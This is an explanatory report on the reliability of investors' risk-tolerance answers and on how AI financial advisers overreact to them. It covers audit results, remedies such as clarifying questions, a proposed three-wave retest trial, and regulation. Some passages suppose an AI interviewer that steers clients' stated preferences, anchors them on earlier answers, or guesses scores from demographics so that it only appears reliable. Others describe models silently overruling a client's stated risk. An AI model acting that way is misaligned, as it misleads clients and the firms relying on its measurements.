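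These percentages depend on how much the invented clients differed. Age would have had less weight if all of them had been in their thirties. Nobody knows the right weight for risk tolerance, but an adviser that almost ignores income is neglecting the client's risk capacity. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found a similar gap when it put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries. The advice depended on which model a household consulted and did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

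Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 models to advise 64 invented investors and found the advice generally suitable. Larger models responded more to the investors' characteristics, which they treat as a strength. That helps when the profile is correct, but a model that responds strongly to a risk answer also passes on more of the error in it. Tests with invented investors can't reveal this problem. Advisory firms could test for it with repeated answers from their own returning clients. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on model fees for their main audit and its checks.

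### Human advisers vary in other ways

In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional and lay advisers how much randomly assigned investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the same team later found that a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as either group's. A human adviser would therefore probably change the investor's portfolio less between March and September than the model would. But if she switched to a different human adviser, the advice she received could change for reasons unrelated to her.

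Human advisers can differ widely in how they score the same client. Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, compared chatbots with about 48 bankers from a single Swiss bank, who scored ten written client descriptions from 1 to 5. For two of the clients, the bankers' scores covered the whole range. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored each client 16 times over several weeks in 2023, and ChatGPT's scores for any one client stayed within two points. This comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because a range tends to widen with more scores and the bankers gave three times as many. For half of the clients, the average scores of chatbots and bankers did not differ significantly. However, the chatbots explained their scores badly and often relied on general rules about age or income that did not fit the client. Both chatbots are now far out of date.

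Hens and Nordlie also estimated what a wrong score costs, using the same expected extra return (5% a year) and variance (0.04) as the earlier example of Merton's formula. With their method,

yearly loss = ½ × risk aversion × variance × (error in stock share)²

Suppose the investor should hold half of her savings in stocks, which implies a risk aversion of 2.5. An error of 10 percentage points in that share costs her the equivalent of 0.05% of her savings a year, or $30 on $60,000. An error of 30 points costs nine times as much, 0.45% or $270. The rare large changes therefore matter more than the average swing suggests. Bakshi and colleagues did not measure losses. A client whose new answer is correct gains from advice that follows it.

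### How much weight one answer deserves

Advice should depend partly on a client's answer to the risk question, because the answer is informative. Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory to work out how much the advice should change with the answer, taking into account that the client's age, education, income and wealth partly predict it.

As before, the answer x is a true score t plus an error e. Let m be the answer we would predict from the facts alone. If the error is unrelated to the facts, m is also the best prediction of t before she answers. Once she has answered, the best linear estimate of her true score lies between m and x:

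estimate of t = m + λ(x − m)

The weight λ is the slope of the line that best predicts t − m from x − m, which is their covariance divided by var(x − m). Since x − m equals (t − m) + e, and the error is unrelated to everything else, the covariance is simply var(t − m). The part that the facts predict drops out of both variances, so var(t − m) = var(t) − var(m) and var(x − m) = var(x) − var(m). Dividing top and bottom by var(x) gives

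λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the reliability of the answer and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the American panel, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33.

If the facts predicted nothing, λ would equal the reliability, 0.47. It is lower because the facts account for some of the stable differences between people but none of the error, so error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

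On a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), the investor's "average risk" answer in March is a 2. If people in her circumstances average 1.75, her estimate is 1.83. In September she answers 1, and the estimate falls to 1.50. Her answer drops by a whole level, but the estimate drops by only a third of a level. An AI adviser that normally recommends 27 percentage points less in stocks for each level lower would cut her share by 9 points instead of 27 if it used the estimate.

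To judge whether the models overreact, we also need to know how strongly each one would respond to a client's true attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimated this by telling the models that answers to the question "are very reliable". Without this assurance, the answer's effect on the advice was 96% to 100% as large in five of the seven models, 89% as large in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% as large in Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a λ of 0.33, it should have been about 33% as large. Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the models moved the advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the answer's reliability justified.

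That conclusion assumes that a model treats an answer as the client's true attitude once it has been told the answer is reliable, which nobody can check. The excess is smaller than reported if the model still discounts the answer, and larger if the assurance makes the model rely on the answer more than it otherwise would. Most of the figure also follows from λ, because any adviser that doesn't discount answers moves 1/0.33, or about three times, as far as one that does.

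The excess shrinks if the answer is more reliable than 0.47:

| Assumed reliability | Weight λ | How many times too far the advice moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The first row probably overstates how much the models overreact, because it counts real changes of mind during the crisis as error. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for stated willingness, and their estimate does not count slow changes like these as error. With that figure, the excess would be roughly 1.6 to 2.2. At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 may not have overreacted at all. But single questions rarely reach 0.80, so most of the models probably rely on the answer too much, perhaps by a factor of two.

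### A warning, extra questions and a clarifying question

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that the answers are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing in advice fell by 4 to 9 points for six models but hardly changed for GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the models did not discount the answers in the way the formula recommends. They moved clients towards a middling portfolio and relied more on age. For clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, the warning raised the average recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22%. For clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance, it lowered the allocation by 6 to 8 percentage points.

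In a separate test with the participants from Berlin and Basel, the researchers also gave the models each person's answers to three questions about how likely they were to make particular investments, such as putting 10% of their income into a growth fund. The swing fell for most models, but the differences in advice between people shrank about as much, and the average recommended stock share fell by 6 to 12 points. Each question concerned a specific product, so the result doesn't show that a proper multi-item risk scale would fail too.

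The third remedy was to ask the client. For 200 of the households, Bakshi and colleagues gave the models each client's previous answer along with her current one. They wrote three versions of each client. The first repeated her previous answer. The second chose a neighbouring statement but, when asked, said she had misunderstood and her previous answer still held. The third chose the same neighbouring statement and said she had deliberately changed her mind.

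A good adviser should give the first two versions the same portfolio and respond to the third. The unwanted swing is the difference in advice between the first two. The averages over all seven models, in percentage points of stocks, were as follows:

| What the model received | Unwanted swing | Response to a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with no explanation | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The same, with the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
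| A clarifying question and the client's reply, as a dialogue | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The same question and reply in one prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The warning halved the unwanted swing but also halved the response to people whose preferences had really changed. The clarifying question removed almost all of the unwanted swing and kept the full response. This held for all seven models. The researchers had set their prompts and analysis before collecting any answers.

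The dialogue seems to have added very little, because putting the same question and reply in one prompt worked almost as well. The improvement came from knowing why the answer had changed. A fixed questionnaire could collect the same information by showing returning clients their previous answer and, if the new one differs, asking them to tick a reason. A conversation would be better only if people explained themselves more accurately in one, which this experiment could not test because it had no human participants.

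The scripted replies were also far clearer than real ones are likely to be. Suppose 70% of clients who misread the question say so, and the other 30% insist they changed their minds. The average unwanted swing would then be 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 36.8, or about 12 points, which is well below 33.5 but far above 1.9. Even 70% may be optimistic, given how poorly the Italian bank clients described their own changes.

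The clarifying question included uncertainty as a third possible explanation, but none of the scripted clients chose it. It may be the most honest reply for anyone who had no settled view before the adviser asked. The script also assumes that the earlier answer was correct. In a real retest, the March answer is as likely to be a mistake as the September one, and a client who makes the same mistake both times is never asked the clarifying question.

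A longer conversation might also widen the swing, because a model could anchor on the client's latest statement, as Bakshi and colleagues note. They gave the model the question in their test, but an ordinary assistant might never ask it.

### When discounting an answer overrules the client

A client who says she will take no financial risk and then receives a portfolio with 22% in stocks seems to have good reason to complain. It is up to her to say how much risk she is willing to take, and the adviser has replaced her answer with a guess.

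The case for discounting her answer is that following it exactly also means guessing that she would say the same next month. When people choose the most cautious option, errors can only have made them look more cautious than they are, so on average their true scores are less cautious than their answers. An adviser who follows every such answer will give many of them the wrong portfolio. Too much caution can also be expensive. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most AI models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years.

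Even a careful calculation can overrule people, so a crude prompt may not fully explain the 22%. In the example above, the calculation turned the investor's September answer of "no risk" into an estimate of 1.50, halfway to "average risk". At 27 points of stocks per level, that adds about 13 points to what she asked for. The formula makes the smallest average error across many clients like her, but it can't be used to determine whether she meant her answer. If she did, the adviser introduced an error by discounting it.

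Discounting also treats people differently when they give the same answer. Two clients who refuse all risk would get different portfolios because one is richer and richer people tend to answer differently. Adding gender to the facts might improve the predictions slightly, but the adviser would move every woman's answer towards the average for women. Many clients would object to that, even if it made the advice more accurate on average.

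Risk capacity is separate from willingness to take risks. If a client wants to take substantial risks but needs the money next year, an adviser can recommend few stocks without doubting her answer. This limits what she does with her money, but she can dispute the reason. If the adviser instead adjusts her stated willingness without telling her, she doesn't know there is anything to dispute.

An adviser needs to discount a client's answers less when it has more of them. If it averages two answers with a reliability of 0.47 each, the reliability of the average is 0.64 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Because averaging removes some noise, the facts predict 29% of the remaining variation instead of 21%. The weight on the client's words rises from 0.33 to (0.64 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.49. For returning clients, Bakshi and colleagues recommend keeping past answers and using their average.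 This works well for momentary errors but is slow to reflect a real change, so it makes sense to ask the client about a large change before averaging it in.

Bakshi and colleagues advise firms that discount answers to do so in a separate calculation that people can check, rather than by instructing the model, and to be able to explain it to the client. An adviser could show the investor the portfolio based on her September answer beside the one that also reflects March, and explain why they differ. If she then chooses the first, discounting her answer further would no longer correct an error.

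## How a retest trial of an AI interviewer would work

A trial that could answer the question would randomly assign people with savings to one of three methods and use it to measure their preferences in March, in September and the following March. One group would fill in a fixed questionnaire. Another would get an adaptive questionnaire, in which a statistical rule picks each question but nobody explains anything. The third would talk to an AI interviewer. The adaptive group would show how much of any gain comes from well-chosen questions rather than from dialogue.

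Each participant would use one method throughout, because a conversation could influence how someone later fills in a form. Random assignment would give the three groups a similar spread of true risk tolerance, which matters because reliability depends on that spread.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The AI interviewer and the questionnaire would each turn ten answers into one score from 0 to 10. Answers to the AI's follow-up questions would count towards the ten, because otherwise it would collect more answers than the questionnaire. Chats also tend to take longer, so people with a questionnaire could spend the leftover time reading something neutral. Everyone would see the same printed definitions of terms such as "average risk". Otherwise, the AI might appear more reliable only because it explained a term that the questionnaire could have explained too.

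The AI would start each interview in a new session, with no access to earlier answers. If it could see the investor's answer from March, it might lead her to repeat that answer in September, which would raise the retest correlation without measuring her preferences more reliably.

The researchers would also keep the model version, its instructions and its settings the same for the whole year. The safest way is to run a downloadable model on their own computers, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts during the trial. The model will be out of date by the time the results appear, so part of the trial should test whether the findings hold for a second model.

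The six-month gap between interviews is a compromise. Valera warns in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that retests a few days apart can make a test look more reliable than it is. The longer gap should weaken people's memory of their answers, but it also gives their preferences time to change, which the third interview helps to account for.

### Why two interviews are not enough

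Suppose the scores from March and September correlate at 0.55, which could reflect error or real change. The sociologist David Heise published a way to tell the two apart in 1969. It treats each observed correlation as the product of the reliability ρ and the stability s of the true scores between the two interviews:

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

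ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.55 and the first and last at 0.50, the reliability is 0.55 × 0.55 / 0.50, or 0.605. The stability between neighbouring interviews is 0.55 / 0.605, or about 0.91. Most of the disagreement between answers then comes from error, and a little comes from real change.

The result depends heavily on the correlation between the first and last interviews. Here the neighbouring correlations are 0.55 in every row:

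| First and last interviews | Reliability | Stability between neighbouring interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | About 1 | 0.55 |

Measurement error lowers all three correlations equally, while real change most lowers the correlation between the first and last interviews. Two interviews would give only one correlation, so nobody could tell the top row from the bottom row.

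In an example from Valera, 74 adults took a test of their knowledge of family planning before a three-day training course, immediately after it and six months later. The first two scores correlated at only 0.59, which would normally suggest an unreliable test, but Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.98. The correlation was low because the course changed some people's knowledge more than others'.

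A conversation about money could also change people's preferences. If the AI persuades some people to take more risk, its retest correlation may fall even if it measures their preferences well at each interview. Heise's method would show this as lower stability in the conversation group than in the others. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, real changes from other causes should be about equally common in all three.

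The method assumes, among other things, that the score is equally reliable at every interview. This could fail if a crash in August made everyone cautious, because people would differ less in September and the same error would make up more of the variation. An alternative by Wiley and Wiley, which Valera also describes, lets reliability vary and assumes only that the error variance stays the same. Both methods give the same reliability for the middle interview, so the researchers could report that figure.

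Heise's method also assumes that errors at different interviews are unrelated, which isn't true if people remember their answers. And it assumes that true scores in the last interview depend on those in the first only through the middle one. This assumption would fail for an investor who is frightened in September and back to her old self in March. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* finds that even minor violations of it can bias the result badly.

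The curve Bagaïni and colleagues fitted implies such a violation, because it includes a part of each person's preference that never changes. Suppose 40% of the true variation can change and half of that carries over from one interview to the next. The true scores then correlate at 0.80 between neighbouring interviews and 0.70 between the first and last. If the actual reliability were 0.60, Heise's formula would give 0.60 × 0.80² / 0.70, or about 0.55.

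### Where the error comes from

A developer who found a reliability of 0.605 would know that 39.5% of the variation is error, but not how to reduce it. Generalizability theory extends the true-score model by separating the error into its sources. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* concludes that simpler methods may be enough for many purposes but can't match the advantages of generalizability theory. An AI interview has enough possible sources of error to justify the extra work.

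The variances below are invented and add up to 1:

| Source of variation | Variance | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 0.50 | See what agrees across interviews, models and scorings |
| The person's state on the day | 0.15 | Interview the same person months apart |
| How a particular model treats a particular person | 0.10 | Have two models interview the same person |
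| The path the conversation happens to take | 0.15 | Repeat the interview the same day in a new session |
| Scoring of the transcript | 0.10 | Score the same transcript many times |

Scoring is the easiest source of variation to study, because the researchers can score each transcript ten times without interviewing anyone again. If the scores vary, they can use the average, which in this example cuts the scoring variance from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises the reliability of one interview from 0.50 to 0.55. Repeated scoring won't reveal whether the scorer misreads vague answers the same way every time. To check for that, human raters or a second model should score some of the transcripts without knowing the person's age or which interview the transcript came from.

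The effect of the conversation's path is harder to isolate. People interviewed twice in one day remember what they said, so their two scores will agree more closely than they otherwise would. The fixed-questionnaire group could repeat its form on the same day for comparison. If people's two interview scores differ more than their two form scores, the extra difference probably comes from the path and the scoring.

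Freezing the model also makes any tendency to misread a particular person repeat in all three interviews. In the example, this raises the retest correlation from 0.50 to 0.60, although only 0.50 of the variation would be reproduced with another model. To check for this, a random subset of the conversation group could talk to a second model after the last interview, when doing so can no longer affect the main results.

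With the same numbers, averaging two interviews held months apart gives a reliability of 0.63 if the same model conducts both and 0.67 if a different model conducts the second. If the models also differ in their average scores, the researchers would have to correct for that difference.

### Changes that leave the correlation alone

Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, points out that instability can appear as a change in the average, the spread or how people rank relative to one another. The retest correlation doesn't detect the first two, so the researchers should also compare averages and spreads, both between groups and from one interview to the next.

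Another useful measure is the reliable change index, which Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2022) list among methods for assessing stability. It divides the change in one person's score by the standard error of that change, to show whether the change is larger than error alone would usually produce. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.54, a score would have to change by about 3.8 points before an adviser could treat the change as real at the usual 5% level. With a reliability of 0.70, about 3.0 points would be enough. Even if the conversation proved clearly more reliable than the questionnaire, many real changes of mind would still be too small to recognise from two scores.

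The researchers could test some sources of error directly with separate groups who take part only once, since running these tests on the main groups would add noise to the retests. For each method, they would randomly vary whether people see the investments described as gains or as losses, whether they watch an upsetting film, or whether they read about a falling or a rising market. A good method should give much the same average score either way. Detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the horror-film effect, takes roughly 390 people per version.

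In the main groups, the researchers would record people's mood at every interview and spread the interviews over several weeks, so that some follow good market news and some follow bad. They could then check whether changes in mood or recent returns correlate with changes in the score.

Two more groups, each interviewed once, would talk to an agent with hidden instructions to lean cautious or bold. These groups would partly serve to check the trial itself, since a design that can't detect deliberate steering is unlikely to detect accidental steering. With 100 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points on the 0–10 scale. The researchers would tell participants about the instructions afterwards. Nobody should invest on the basis of these scores.

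### How a useless score could look stable

Remembered answers could look like stable preferences even in a three-wave trial. Suppose people have only weak preferences, make up much of their first answer and repeat it from memory. If the preference has a variance of 0.2, the remembered invention 0.5 and fresh error 0.3, the correlation between any two waves would be 0.70. Heise's formula would then give a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 1, although real preferences explain only a fifth of the variation. To check for this, researchers could ask people after the final interview what they said last time. If the correlation is high only among those who remember, memory explains much of it.

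An AI could also ignore everything the investor says about risk and guess her score from her age, education, income and wealth. These barely change in six months, so the score's retest correlation would be close to 1. The score would even pass an ordinary validity check. In the American survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, those facts predicted 21% of the variation in people's answers, so the guessed score would correlate with the answers at √0.21, or about 0.46. That isn't far below the correlation of 0.54 between two real measures of risk tolerance.

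But an adviser would learn nothing from the guess, because the adviser already has those facts. The trial should therefore test whether the score predicts later choices among people of similar age, education, income and wealth. It should also compare how strongly scores correlate with age in the conversation and questionnaire groups. If the correlation is much stronger in the conversation group, the AI is probably guessing.

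The later choices should involve real money. Three months after the last interview, each participant could make a dozen decisions about dividing $100 between a savings account and a share fund, and the researchers would carry out one decision for a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. A dozen decisions are better than one because single choices are noisy.

This test can't show which method is more reliable. If raising the reliability from 0.54 to 0.70 changed nothing else, a correlation of 0.25 with later choices would rise only to about 0.28, and detecting that increase would take about 11,000 people per group. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero would take about 240 per group. The test is still worth including because it could show that the conversation produces stable scores that are almost unrelated to what people do.

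### How many people

The main test compares the groups on the correlation between their first two interviews. The Berlin study also had a six-month gap, and its 0–10 rating had a retest correlation of 0.54. An improvement to 0.70 would reach the level Grable wants from a risk questionnaire.

Correlations are awkward to compare directly because their sampling error depends on their size. Fisher's transformation largely removes this problem:

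z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

It turns 0.54 into 0.604 and 0.70 into 0.867, a difference of 0.263. The transformed correlation from n people has a variance of 1/(n − 3). For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people per group is

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.263²

or about 230. That is 690 people for three groups, all of whom have to come back. In the survey by Chapman and colleagues, 73% returned after six months. If the same share came back each time, the researchers would have to start with about 430 people per group to have 230 complete all three interviews.

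Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more people. If the adaptive questionnaire reached 0.62 and the conversation 0.70, detecting the difference would take about 780 people per group. Estimates of Heise's reliability are also less precise than a plain correlation. With 230 people, the 95% interval around the 0.605 in the earlier example would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.75. Comparing two groups on Heise's reliability would take about 460 people per group if the neighbouring correlations were 0.54 in one group and 0.70 in the other, with a stability of 0.91 in both.

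Heise's method can give impossible estimates when the sample is small. In one of Valera's examples, an attitude test given to 30 students, the estimated stability was above 1, the maximum for a correlation. A trial with 230 people per group should therefore use the plain retest correlation as its main result and Heise's estimate to help interpret it.

### What would count for and against conversation

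With this many tests, a researcher who looked long enough would find one that favoured the chatbot. The trial should therefore fix its main comparison and pass marks before the first interview. Bakshi and colleagues did this for their scripted clarifying question, which had to reduce the unwanted swing, keep at least 80% of the response to a real change, and move the average advice for unchanged clients by less than 3 percentage points. All seven models met the first two criteria, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed the third.

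A reasonable rule for this trial is that the conversation must have a significantly higher retest correlation than the fixed questionnaire, and that the average scores must differ by less than half a point. A larger difference doesn't prove that the conversation is wrong, since it may have cleared up a common misunderstanding. But the developer would have to show that it did, for example by testing people's understanding in both groups.

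| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Conversation beats both questionnaires, with similar averages and no closer link to age | Dialogue reduces error |
| Conversation beats the fixed form but not the adaptive one | Choosing questions well may be enough |
| Conversation has the highest retest correlation, but its scores follow age more closely or predict choices worse | The AI is probably guessing or steering |
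| Conversation has a lower retest correlation and lower stability, but similar reliability by Heise's method | The conversations may be changing people's preferences |
| Conversation is less reliable by both methods | Dialogue adds error |

A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret in a trial of this size. If both methods scored 0.54, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.13 to 0.13, so the AI interviewer could still be meaningfully better or worse than the questionnaire.

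The trial could also test the clarifying question on real people. After recording the final scores, the researchers would show everyone their previous score and ask about any large change. Questionnaire users would tick a reason, and the others would explain the change to the AI. If people can tell mistakes from changes of mind, those who say the new score was a mistake should make later choices that fit the old score better than the new one.

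### What regulators ask of firms

European rules already require firms to check the information they collect from clients. *ESMA's Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, from the European Union's securities regulator, say that this information should be reliable and consistent. Firms should look for contradictions, such as ambitious goals from a cautious client, and contact the client to resolve them. Online questionnaires should explain unclear questions, for example in pop-up boxes, and firms should consider alerting clients whose answers conflict.

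ESMA also tells firms not to rely on self-assessment. A firm should ask clients how large a loss they would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable taking risks. This seems sensible, since a stated loss is easier to turn into a portfolio than a word like "comfortable". But in the retest evidence, people's ratings of themselves were more stable than their choices in tasks. A question about an acceptable loss is neither a self-rating nor a task, so a firm that switches to it should test how often clients give the same answer when asked again.

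ESMA seems to use "reliable" to mean accurate, up to date and free of contradictions. A client's answers can meet that standard on Monday, and the client can still give a different but equally consistent set on Friday. To address this, Bakshi and colleagues propose that suitability assessments report how much the advice would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim that current rules require it.

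ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) says firms should tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot. Firms should also test their systems for accuracy, fairness and reliability in various market conditions, and record any modifications. If clients all seem more cautious after a software update, those records would help an adviser check whether the update caused the change. The statement also covers employees who use tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge.

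American rules and guidance are similar in spirit, and none of those cited here sets a minimum retest correlation. The suitability rule of FINRA, which oversees brokers, lists risk tolerance among the facts a broker should try to obtain. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest has covered brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors since 2020. In 2016 FINRA recommended that firms resolve contradictory answers and check from time to time whether a client's profile had changed. In 2017 SEC staff advised robo-advisers to consider whether their questions were clear and how they dealt with inconsistent answers. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules also apply when they use generative AI.

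These rules apply to regulated firms, but an investor can get much the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot. *Professional Adviser's FCA (2026)* reports that a board member of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority thinks the line between regulated and unregulated AI advice is blurring. The European guidance may change, since ESMA plans to review and streamline it, according to *A&O Shearman's ESMA Programming Document For 2027–2029*.

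### How often to ask again

ESMA leaves the timing of updates largely to firms but warns against changing a client's profile too often. It suggests that firms check for changes made soon after the previous one, especially just before a recommended investment, because someone may have encouraged the client to change her answers to make a product appear suitable. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) reports that the robo-adviser Wealthfront set its own limit of one change of risk score a month and encouraged people who attempted more than three changes a year to find another manager.

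Their mathematical model explains why asking less often can help. An adviser who rarely asks misses real changes in the client's attitude. An adviser who asks every month hears too much about last month's market. In the model, a client who has just seen poor returns overstates her risk aversion:

reported risk aversion = actual risk aversion × exp(−β × average surprise)

The average surprise is how far monthly returns since the last contact were, on average, above or below what she should have expected. β is how strongly she reacts to it. If β is 4 and returns fell short by an average of 5 percentage points a month, she overstates her risk aversion by about 22%. Over a longer gap between contacts, good and bad months partly cancel out, so the average surprise is usually smaller.

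Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how far the adviser's estimate of her risk tolerance is from the truth on average. Let φ be the number of months between contacts, σ the monthly volatility of the market, p the monthly chance that something in her own life changes her attitude, and v the typical size of such a change. With q = p(φ − 1)/2,

error ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + v²)]

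The first part comes from her reaction to the market and shrinks as φ grows. The second comes mainly from changes the adviser hasn't heard about, and it grows. The table uses their example values of 5% for p, 0.64 for v and a market volatility of 20% a year:

| Months between contacts | Error if β is 4 | Error if β is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 6 | 13% | 10% |
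| 12 | 18% | 16% |

A client who reacts strongly to the market should hear from the adviser about every four months, and a calmer client every two or three. The gaps should be longer when markets are more volatile and shorter when the client's life is less settled. Capponi and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse when clients choose when to talk, since they are more likely to get in touch after extreme returns. This is a concern for AI assistants because people can consult them at any time.

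The months in the table depend on values chosen for illustration. In the model, the adviser replaces the old answer with the new one each time. An adviser who averaged the answers instead could ask more often.

The retest trial could supply better values. Because its interviews would take place on different dates, the researchers could estimate how strongly scores react to recent returns (β) under each method, and they could use Heise's stability to estimate how fast people really change. If a sympathetic AI made frightened investors sound even more frightened, β would be higher for the conversation than for the form, and an adviser who relied on conversations should leave longer gaps between them.
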